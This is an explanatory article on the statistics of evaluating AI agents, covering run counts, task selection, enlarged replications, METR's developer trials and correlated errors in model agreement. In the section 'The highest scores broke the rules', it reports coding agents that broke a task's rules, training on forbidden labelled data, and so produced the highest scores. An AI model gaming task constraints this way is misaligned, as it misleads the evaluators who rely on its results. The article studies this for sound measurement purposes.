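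People who evaluate the newest agents see much less of this saving. GPT-6 Astra scored 7 points higher than its predecessor on the coding index but cost about 15 percent more per task. The tasks also get harder. Between May and November 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the software-engineering part of its index from SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA to DeepSWE, then to FrontierCode, and then to a newer version of FrontierCode, and it replaced its command-line tasks with harder ones. People who keep testing the same level of ability can expect to afford many more runs next year, but those who follow the best agents probably can't count on that.

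When only runs get cheaper, the best number of runs per task rises with the square root of the ratio of task cost to run cost. If a run in the earlier example cost 30 cents instead of $3, the best number would rise from 8 to about 26.

### What the savings risk

An experimenter can estimate the two variances from a small pilot before choosing a design. Suppose two runs on each of 50 tasks disagree on 10 of the tasks. The estimated within-task variance is then 0.10, with a plausible range of about 0.06 to 0.17. That is precise enough for choosing the number of runs per task. If a task costs $300 and a run costs $3, the calculated number could be anywhere from 5 to 14 instead of 8, but either extreme would raise the variance of the final estimate by only about 2 percent. The pilot is much less reliable for planning a study of fixed tasks, where the calculated number of runs could be wrong by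 a factor of nearly two.

The pilot also needs Wang's correction for small numbers of runs. In a test on mathematics questions with five answers each, uncorrected variance estimates were typically off by 70 percent even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions didn't help, because each one contributed the same bias.

**Partial credit** can give more information about a run than a pass or a fail, which may be the only result of an hour's work by a coding agent. For a given average, scores between 0 and 1 can't vary more than pass-or-fail results, and they often vary less, but they can still vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents do office work in web applications, one model's partial-credit scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although every run started from the same state. On an expense claim, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

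Partial credit also changes what the score measures. A patch that passes nine out of ten checks may be useless if the one it fails is whether the program starts. FrontierCode therefore gives zero to any patch that fails an essential check, and between 70 and 100 percent to patches that pass them all. Artificial Analysis instead replaced partial credit with pass or fail for its questions about code in July 2026.

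Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, can be used to choose tasks adaptively. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes a typical procedure. After each result, the program updates its estimate of the agent's ability and chooses the task expected to be most informative, usually one the agent has about an even chance of solving.

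*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) tested this approach on earlier results from a 500-task benchmark. The success rate on 25 random tasks differed from the score on all 500 by 7.0 points on average. Adjusting for the tasks' difficulty reduced the error to 4.8 points, and choosing the 25 tasks adaptively reduced it to 3.2. More than half of the improvement therefore came from knowing the difficulties, which requires results from many earlier agents. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) tries to avoid this requirement by predicting difficulty from the problem statement, the tests, the reference solution and the code.

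An average error of 3.2 points is small enough to place an agent on a leaderboard, but too large to detect a 2-point improvement. It also leaves out some run-to-run noise, because the short test and the full score used the same attempts. Wang argues that this noise prevents any small set of questions from giving a reliable signal. That claim is too pessimistic for agents of very different ability, but it seems right for two versions of the same agent.

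**Dropping very easy and very hard tasks.** A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't help rank them. Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts solved, which removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks in his benchmarks. The rankings remained similar even for agents with unfamiliar harnesses, but predictions of the full score became much worse. In his hardest test, the remaining tasks put about 90 percent of pairs of agents in the right order. The other 10 percent probably include many pairs with close scores, the kind that a developer testing a small change cares about.

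The method also depends on old results. On Wang's website, 20 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are solved by none of the 150 models, and for SWE-bench Pro the figure is 39 percent. If an experimenter drops those tasks, a new agent that can solve them gets no credit. Dropping the tasks that every agent solves would hide a new version's failure on something that used to work.

Selecting tasks using the same agent's results is worse. Suppose a developer keeps only the tasks that an agent failed in one pass, changes the prompt and runs those tasks again. If the agent's average success rate is 50 percent and the within-task variance is 0.10, it would solve about 20 percent of them on the second pass even if the new prompt had no effect, because some of the first failures were due to chance.

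*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replayed public results to find how much of a benchmark must be run to reach the same verdict on two agents as the full benchmark. The partial run had to give few wrong verdicts, include a fair share of tasks from every group (such as each code repository), and reach a verdict for at least 75 percent of pairs of agents. AppWorld, a benchmark about operating everyday apps, needed 15 percent of its tasks to meet these requirements, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90 percent. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, the method rarely gave a wrong verdict, but it gave no verdict for 94 percent of pairs.

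Running the cheapest tasks first saved money but led to wrong decisions. On tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 12 percent of the cost but didn't represent all the domains well. Testing on those tasks alone led to rejecting the better agent in four of the five cases where it was ahead by more than 5 points. The error rate is uncertain because the comparison covered only four agents, but cheap tasks are likely to differ from expensive ones on other benchmarks too.

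A harness that works better with a cheap model may not work better with an expensive one. In the earlier results from Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B did better in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent, while Devstral-2 did far worse, so a team that chose its harness using Qwen3-32B would have picked the wrong one for Devstral-2. Cheap models are safer for finding faults in the evaluation itself, such as broken tests or too little memory, before the expensive runs begin.

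### When a few runs are enough

More runs are worth buying only if they could improve a decision by more than they cost. Suppose a team has to choose between two versions of an agent and can switch for free. It expects the true difference in their scores to follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The team tests both on the same 500 tasks and adopts the one with the higher score. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points and a run costs $7.09, the results are:

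| Passes per agent | Average gain over a random choice | Total cost | Value of one point at which the added passes pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 points | $7,090 | $13,000 |
| 3 | 0.68 points | $21,270 | $107,000 |
| 9 | 0.75 points | $63,810 | $590,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first pass. A team that values one point at $50,000 should stop there, even though it has a 26 percent chance of choosing the worse agent. Nine passes would reduce that chance to 11 percent, but most of the mistakes the extra passes prevent involve agents that are almost equally good. The team doesn't need a statistically significant result, because it has to use one of the two versions either way. It would need the larger study to publish a claim that one is better.

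A team comparing many agents can also use partial runs to settle the clear cases and save the full benchmark for the close ones, as Huang suggests for leaderboards.

A single run can be enough when someone can check its result directly. Wang wouldn't object to a sample of one if a model proved an important open problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how often the model finds one.

When a mistake would be very expensive, even hundreds of runs can be worth the money. To show that an agent deletes the wrong data in at most 1 percent of attempts at a task, you need 299 runs without that mistake, which would cost about $2,100 at $7.09 each. That is little compared with losing a company's only copy of its customer records, and for an agent with access to those records, a 1 percent risk would still be too high.

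## What happened when small studies of coding agents were enlarged?

Researchers have enlarged several small studies of coding agents by repeating the same tasks, adding new ones or recruiting more people. The larger studies confirmed most of the large effects but few of the small differences between agents. Some errors remained just as large because they didn't depend on sample size.

### A lead that came from one run

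Jarmak overturned her own result with only three runs per configuration, as the lead shrank from 0.054 to 0.0035. Her tool, CodeProbe, builds tasks from changes that developers have already merged into a project. In the original comparison, the one task with a gain of 0.300 added 0.060 (0.300/5) to the average over five tasks. That was more than the whole lead, so the other four tasks together slightly favoured the other configuration. In the repeats, both configurations scored 0.800 on that task every time, so the gain fell to 0.000.

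The upper limit of the confidence interval for the remaining lead was 0.0074, so three runs were enough to rule out a lead of 0.054 on these five tasks, if the scores are as stable as they looked. They may be less stable, because the configuration that scored 0.800 three times in a row had scored unusually low in the first comparison. If one in ten of its runs is that low, three new runs will include no such run 73 percent of the time, and the interval will then be too narrow.

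### From three runs to fifty-two

*Identical Runs, Different Results*, by Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia and Szilard Pafka, enlarged a study much further, on a single task. The agent receives a working program that uses eight facts, such as the airline, route and departure time, to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The agent edits the program to improve its predictions and can run 40 experiments. It may train the program on 100,000 flights from 2005 and check it on 100,000 from 2006. The researchers then score the result on a million other flights from 2006 that no agent sees.

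The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. Guessing scores 50 percent, and the original program scores 71.48 percent. With a million flights, the scoring adds only about 0.05 points of random error, so nearly all the variation between runs comes from the agents and the servers behind them.

The first study ran each of six harnesses three times with each of six hosted models. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best harness averaged 2.1 points more than the worst, but the best and worst runs of a single harness were also typically 2.1 points apart. Six equally good harnesses would show a similar gap. Results were similar for three other models. For the remaining two, one harness scored clearly lower than the others after using little of the computing time it was allowed.

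The second study used the three harnesses with the highest averages on one hosting service, although the first study's results weren't enough to rank them reliably. It paired each harness with two models and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times, for 312 runs in all. The table leaves out ten runs that broke the task's rules.

| Harness and model | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation |
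|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 73.61 | 1.04 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 73.79 | 1.12 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 74.00 | 0.97 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 74.03 | 0.96 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 74.41 | 1.09 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 74.56 | 1.25 |

The six averages span 0.95 points, less than the typical standard deviation of one agent's runs (1.07). To check how often a three-run comparison would go wrong, the researchers took pairs of agents with the same model and compared the averages of every possible set of three runs from each. The weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of cases, depending on the pair, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

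Even 52 runs were too few to rank all the harnesses. Detecting the widest gap between two harnesses would take about 113 runs of each with GLM-5.3 Flash and 66 with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, according to the usual power formula. Pi and Hermes were only 0.15 points apart with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and detecting a true gap of that size would take more than 800 runs of each.

A third study ran the same three harnesses 52 times each on GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash. The larger model scored 0.91 points higher on average, with a 95 percent interval of 0.66 to 1.15. Detecting a gain of that size takes about 21 runs of each model, while telling apart even the best and worst harnesses on GLM-5.3 takes about 39 runs of each. If each model were run only once, the smaller one would score higher 28 percent of the time.

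The first study had already run each of these two models eight or nine times with the same harnesses. It found a gain of 0.75 points, 1.7 standard errors above zero. The estimate was roughly right but couldn't be distinguished from chance. With nine runs of each model, a true gain of 0.91 points produces a significant result slightly less than half the time.

### What three runs were enough to show

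In the second study, every run that followed the rules beat the original program, by about 2.6 points on average. The average of three runs has a standard error of 1.07/√3, or about 0.6 points, so a three-run study would typically find a gain about four standard errors above zero. The comparison is also easier because the original program's score is fixed and only the runs' scores vary.

Neither three runs nor 302 could show that the agents always improve the program. In the third study, with the larger model, 2 of the 144 runs that followed the rules delivered the original program unchanged.

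Three runs per harness were also enough to reveal a large difference in cost. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the job cost an average of $0.08 in pi and $1.86 in Claude Code at list prices. Claude Code's cheapest run cost $1.21, and pi's most expensive cost $0.11. A t-test on the logarithms of the six costs gives a p-value of about 0.001. That p-value is too low because this pair had the widest gap among six harnesses, but a 23-fold difference is hard to attribute to luck when repeated runs differ by a factor of two or three.

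The usage records show that most of the gap came from caching. At each step, an agent sends the model its whole growing history, and model services charge less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. The cache supplied 97 to 98 percent of pi's input but only 2 to 11 percent of Claude Code's. With pi's share of cached input, Claude Code's runs would have cost about $0.20 each. Claude Code also made little use of the cache with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same service, the cache supplied 96 to 97 percent of its input. The three runs were therefore evidence about Claude Code with one model on one service, not evidence that it is always expensive.

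### The highest scores broke the rules

The rules let an agent check its program on the labelled flights from 2006 but not train the program on them. They also forbid predictions that depend on which other flights are in the batch being scored. In the second study, the researchers traced how every delivered program used the data and found that ten of the 312 runs broke one of these rules, five runs for each rule. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study. Excluding all ten lowers the best score from 82.93 to 76.95.

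Three runs drawn at random would include one of the ten only about 9 percent of the time, so most small studies would miss the problem. A team that did draw one of these runs would probably choose it as its best result.

A few such runs can also change a ranking. Five of the ten came from Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash. Counting them raises Hermes's average from 73.79 to 74.27, which would have made Hermes rather than OpenCode look like the best harness for that model.

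None of these agents saw the hidden flights. The programs that trained on the labelled flights from 2006 probably did predict better, because they had learned from more recent data. Their high scores were accurate, but the agents weren't allowed to write such programs.

### Keeping the best of three

A few runs can be useful even when they can't rank agents. A team can run an agent three times, reject any program that breaks the rules, and keep the one that does best on the flights the agent was allowed to check. In the second study, choosing a program this way raised the median score by 0.81 points over a single run (95 percent interval 0.63 to 0.98). With ten runs, the gain was 1.36 points.

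Most of the benefit of going from one run to three was protection against a bad run. The 5th percentile of the delivered scores rose by 1.35 points, while the 95th rose by only 0.54.

Three runs of the small model were almost as good as one run of the large model, and much cheaper. The median program scored 74.73 after three runs with GLM-5.3 Flash and 74.82 after one run with GLM-5.3. At list prices without cache discounts, the three runs cost between $1.35 and $2.49, depending on the harness, and the single run cost between $8.61 and $10.67. A team would also have to pay to check the programs.

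### The same programs a year later

The flights agents used for checking and the hidden flights both came from 2006. To find out how much of the improvement would last, the researchers retrained all 464 working programs from the second and third studies in the same way and tested them on a million flights from 2007. The table shows the results in AUC points and excludes runs that broke the rules.

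| Result | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the original program | 2.80 | 0.92 |
| Programs worse than the original | 0 of 446 | 33 of 446 |
| Gap between the best and worst of the six agents | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Typical run-to-run standard deviation | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| Gain from keeping the best of three | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.91 | 0.27 |

Two thirds of the agents' improvement disappeared on the 2007 flights. The original program scored slightly higher on those flights than on the 2006 ones, so the later year wasn't harder to predict. With 446 runs, the 2006 gain of 2.80 points has a standard error of only about 0.05, yet it was three times the gain on the 2007 flights. Scoring more runs on 2006 flights would have made the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the 2007 result.

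The apparent finding that the larger model helped pi more than OpenCode also became doubtful. On the 2006 flights, the larger model raised pi's score by 1.52 points and OpenCode's by 0.55, a difference of 3.3 standard errors. The researchers had noticed this pattern in earlier data and warned that it needed a fresh test. On the 2007 flights, the difference between the two gains was 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

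### From ten tasks to fifty

Repeating one task hundreds of times doesn't show how agents do on other tasks. In *Consistency Amplifies*, Mehta (2026) ran three models five times on each of ten SWE-bench tasks, and a later version of the study covers 50 tasks and four models. The later version has 1,750 runs, of which 1,000 compare the models and the other 750 appear to test additional instructions.

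The table gives the percentage of runs that solved the task and the variation in the number of steps an agent takes on a task, measured by the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| Model | Solved, 10 tasks | Solved, 50 tasks | Variation, 10 tasks | Variation, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 58 | 65 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini | not tested | 50 | not tested | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 44 | 32 | 30 |
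| Llama (3.1 70B, then Llama 4) | 4 | 18 | 47 | 58 |

Claude came first and Llama last in both versions, even though the Llama model had changed. The success rates were less stable than the rankings, and GPT-5's rose by 12 points. A change of that size isn't surprising with only ten tasks. If the variances are similar to those of SWE-bench Verified, the average over ten tasks has a standard error of about 13 points, however many times each task is repeated.

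*When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, a companion paper, adds that the ten original tasks all came from one project, the astronomy library astropy. The later version has exactly the same variation figures for Claude and GPT-5 on astropy as the original, so it probably kept those runs. If it did, GPT-5 succeeded in 32 percent of its runs on astropy and about 48 percent on the other four projects.

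The first version also reported that the more consistent models solved more tasks. But with only three models, two unrelated rankings match perfectly by chance one time in six. The pattern did not hold once Gemini was added, because Gemini varied more than GPT-5 but solved more tasks. That exception could also be due to chance, since the confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap (42 to 56 percent for Gemini and 36 to 52 percent for GPT-5). The later version's abstract no longer includes the claim or a comparison of how early each model's runs diverged.

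The ranking of the models by variation has better support. The companion paper found the same ranking on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and two unrelated rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24. The companion paper's conclusion that consistency is a stable property of a model on any benchmark is still much broader than results from two benchmarks can support.

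The finding that agents often repeat their mistakes grew stronger. In the first version, 71 percent of Claude's failures came from making the same wrong assumption in all five runs of a task. Claude failed 21 of its 50 runs, and 15 of those failures came from just three tasks. The later version counts tasks on which a model submitted a patch in all five runs and none of the patches passed the tests. There were 19 such tasks for GPT-5 and 33 for Llama 4, accounting for 68 and 80 percent of those models' failed runs. The two definitions differ, so the percentages aren't comparable, but the finding no longer depends on only three tasks.

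The larger study also shows that ten tasks from a single project could have suggested either that an instruction helps or that it does harm. In one experiment, GPT-5 was instructed to write a test before editing the code. Its success rate over all 50 tasks barely changed, from 44.4 to 44.0 percent, but it rose by 4 points on astropy and by 6 on each of two other projects, and fell by 8 and 10 points on the remaining two. According to the later version, the rate fell on those two because writing tests uses up steps that the agent needs for hard tasks. That may be true, but with about 50 runs per project in each condition, chance alone typically moves the difference by 5 or 6 points.

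### Trials that more data didn't cure

More data doesn't help when the missing cases differ systematically from the ones in the study. Two trials of software developers, one small and one larger, are an example. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 experienced developers to list tasks they planned to do in their own projects. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers randomly chose whether the developer could use AI.

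The developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterward they believed it had made them 20 percent faster, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, whereas the developers' estimate after the tasks corresponds to about 80.

The trial was too small to measure the slowdown precisely, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. But that interval excludes any speedup, which is enough to show that the developers' impression that they were faster was wrong for these tasks and the AI tools of early 2025. If other developers shared that impression, asking a thousand of them how much faster they felt would only have measured the same mistake more precisely.

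METR, the research organisation that ran the first trial, started a larger one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). They took 4 percent less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more), and both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

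The change from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster is about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it, but the tools, the pay and the choice of tasks also changed between the trials. METR thinks AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much more.

The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

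Suppose AI halves the time for 30 percent of tasks and doesn't affect the rest, and developers hold back every task it speeds up. The trial would then show no effect, and adding tasks would only narrow the interval around zero. METR's developers held back only some tasks, so the bias was smaller, but METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower limit on the true speedup.

Random assignment couldn't prevent this, because the developers chose which tasks to submit before the assignment. It also didn't ensure that they finished the tasks. Some were less likely to complete a task if they weren't allowed to use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

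Some of this selection was already present in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. TFD found a speedup of 6 percent over the whole sample, 12 percent for tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent for the others. This fits METR's explanation, but TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference larger.

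TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those that gained most from AI. Under these assumptions, the estimated speedup was 20 percent. TFD presents this as a rough and deliberately high estimate, since nobody has data on the missing tasks.

METR plans to measure the effect mostly by changing the study design. Its options include shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which every developer receives a fixed task. Another option is to assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but METR expects it to worsen selection bias among developers and lower statistical power.

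## When does agreement between runs show that an answer is right?

Agreement is evidence for an answer only if runs agree more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a number:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if right ÷ chance of agreement if wrong)

Suppose a question has five possible answers, a single run is right 60 percent of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), and three runs give the same answer. If errors are independent and fall evenly on the four wrong options, each wrong option comes up in 10 percent of runs. The other two runs both match the first 36 percent of the time when it is right (0.6 × 0.6) and 1 percent of the time when it is wrong (0.1 × 0.1). Agreement therefore multiplies the odds by 36, to 54 to 1, so the shared answer is right with probability 98 percent.

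If one of the wrong options is tempting, the three runs might agree 80 percent of the time when the answer is right and 40 percent of the time when it is wrong. Agreement is then only twice as likely for a right answer, so the odds that the answer is right rise to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent. The experimenter sees three matching answers in both cases, but the chance of an error is now 25 percent instead of 2 percent.

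An experimenter can estimate the two chances from tasks with known answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students on a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The students wrote their own prompts and asked each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

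In 77 percent of GPQA cases, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's 50 answers matched. The majority answer was right in 52 percent of those cases, compared with 48 percent of all cases, so strong agreement raises confidence in the answer by only 4 percentage points. These figures imply that strong agreement occurred in about 83 percent of the cases where the majority was right and 71 percent of those where it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.2.

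Agreement was more useful for GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, when students asked it to reason step by step. Strong agreement then occurred in about 73 percent of cases where the answer was right and 39 percent where it was wrong, close to the 80 and 40 percent in the example. It raised confidence that the answer was right from 58 to 72 percent. Some of the answer keys may be wrong, which would make agreement look like weaker evidence than it was. The models date from 2025 and answered without tools, so these percentages are no guide to current coding agents, but the same calculation works for them.

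### How independent runs share an error

Runs that are independent given the task and the configuration can still make the same error, just as independent rolls of a loaded die can mostly come up six.

Suppose an agent gives its most common answer to each question in 90 percent of runs, and that answer is right for 60 percent of questions. Three independent runs will all give that answer 73 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Seeing all three give it therefore leaves confidence at 60 percent, and more runs wouldn't change that.

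Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a model's stable preference for one wrong answer is enough to explain wrong consensus. They had five open-weight models answer each question in four batches of 32 runs. For each batch whose most common answer was wrong, they used the other batches to estimate how often the model gives each answer, then simulated independent draws at those rates. The simulated batches agreed about as strongly as the real ones for every model, on both GPQA and AIME, so a stable preference was enough to produce the consensus.

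On Ding's GPT-4.1 data, the same simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78 percent on AIME. The students' different prompts may account for the rest, because rewording a prompt can change which answer the model gives most often.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the fifth of GPT-4.1 batches with the strongest agreement. The most common answer was right in 42 to 83 percent of these batches, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark. In every setting, that was better than the accuracy of a single answer, which ranged from 12 to 55 percent. But in the worst setting, the most common answer was still wrong more often than right.

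Nearly all runs can also agree because they share the same prompt. When two students asked GPT-4.1 mini the same GPQA question, the most common answer differed between their batches of answers 40 percent of the time. Even when at least 49 of one student's 50 answers matched, the most common answer in the other student's batch was different 17 percent of the time. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content for only 56 percent of 48 questions.

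### The effective number of runs

Shared errors limit how much information extra runs can add. If the errors of any two of n runs have a correlation of ρ across questions, the variance of the runs' average is larger than for independent runs by the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ, as it was for repeated runs of one task. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides n by this factor to find how many independent runs would carry as much information:

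effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten runs with a correlation of 0.3 between them give as much information as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent runs. Adding more runs raises this effective number toward a limit of 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 3.3 here.

| Actual runs | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
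| Ceiling | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 that Mustahsan and colleagues found between runs on GAIA imply ceilings between 3.3 and 1.3.

The correlation has to be measured between errors, not answers. A model that accepts all correct work and rejects all incorrect work gives perfectly correlated verdicts across runs, but only because it is always right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect items. Two reasoning models had seemed to give much more correlated verdicts than the other models, but this calculation removed the difference.

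Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8 percent. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent by majority vote.

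The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of these, or 90.9 percent. If the models had been independent, the expected figure would have been 99.99 percent. They were unanimous on about 40 percent of the pairs that the panel judged correctly and 10 percent of those it judged wrongly, so unanimity multiplied the odds that the panel was right by about 4. Agreement from one additional, independent model that was right 68 percent of the time would have raised the odds about as much. Some of the 29 unanimous answers counted as wrong may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority, since people often disagree about such sentences.

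Using more models didn't help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on three sets of similar questions and found that the models' votes together were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes.

### Unanimous mistakes in data analysis

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a table of statistics on gene activity and asked for lists of genes that met stated criteria. Each model answered each prompt ten times. On a prompt asking for the top 20 borderline genes, each model repeated its own list in all ten runs. Riasat scored these lists against the output of DESeq2, a standard statistical program, by dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. Gemini 3 scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero. The three models were equally consistent, so their consistency didn't show which list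 was right.

Claude also scored zero on the simplest prompt, and on another it listed 20 names per run that were not in the table. The table may not have reached the model properly. If so, ten runs through the same setup would repeat the fault, just as a shared memory limit can make every run fail.

Agents that write and run their own analyses also sometimes give the same wrong answer in every run. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other GPT-6 Astra, on 36 claims from three published studies of Alzheimer's disease. The agents used the raw patient data to classify each claim as supported, contradicted or undetermined, and each agent analyzed every study three times. The code from all 18 runs reproduced the numbers that the agents reported, but each agent matched the experts' conclusion in only 79 of 108 judgments (73.1 percent).

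One claim was about progression to dementia, which had occurred in six of 36 people with two warning signs and in two of more than 340 people without them. The experts considered the claim supported because it held under all 16 ways of analysing the data and in 98 percent of resamples of the participants. Claude agreed with them in all three of its runs. GPT-6 Astra called the claim undetermined in all three of its runs because so few people had progressed, although its own confidence interval excluded the possibility of no effect.

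On another claim, the agents' roles were reversed. The association appeared in only 68 percent of resamples, so the experts called the claim undetermined. GPT-6 Astra did too in all three runs, while Claude called it supported in all three. More runs of either agent would probably have repeated its verdict. A single run of the other agent would have shown that the two disagreed, but not which was right. Neither agent ever called a supported claim contradicted or a contradicted claim supported, so the errors were all about how much evidence is enough, and experts can differ on that too.

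Several analyses within a single run can agree because they share the same flaw. In one run on the second claim, Claude relied on the fact that 94 percent of its alternative analyses were statistically significant, even though its own resampling interval included zero. The alternative analyses all used the same participants, so if those participants were unrepresentative by chance, nearly all of the analyses would be misleading in the same way.

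### Different models make the same mistakes

Using several models does not fully solve the problem, because their errors are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. On another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

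Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when their wrong answers match more often. Suppose each model is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the other. If they give the same wrong answer 33 percent of the time when both are wrong, an answer they share is right with probability 87 percent. If they do so 60 percent of the time, the probability falls to 79 percent. In practice, it is likely lower, because models also tend to be wrong on the same questions.

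When models all give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key is sometimes wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of the 160, every model chose the same "wrong" option, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

Both explanations probably apply to the agents in *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report on a system for analysing agents' logs. Four models in the same harness judged which of 2,737 warnings from code security scanners were real. All four were wrong on 574 of them. If each model had made errors independently at its own rate, that would have happened about 120 times.

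Nearly half of the 574 warnings came from a single code repository. Only 5 percent of that repository's warnings are labeled real, but the code that the agents cited does look exploitable, so the labels may be wrong. Without that repository, all four agents were wrong on 309 warnings, compared with about 65 expected if their errors were independent. Differences in difficulty explain some of the remaining excess, since even unrelated agents would tend to fail on the same hard cases.

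The warnings also affected how the agents worked. Two different models handling the same warning had a more similar mix of actions (0.58, where 1 means identical) than one model handling two different warnings (0.29). On warnings about web-page code and network security, each of the four agents was right only about a quarter of the time. Since there were only two possible verdicts, agreement on those warnings would usually be on the wrong verdict.

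Software engineers encountered shared errors long before language models existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers proposed making critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and taking the majority output. This should work very well if the versions fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Without communicating with each other, the students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

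The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of fault, especially in the geometry calculations. The students had worked separately but from the same specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures to students interpreting ambiguous parts of the specification in the same way and to similarities in their designs and reasoning.

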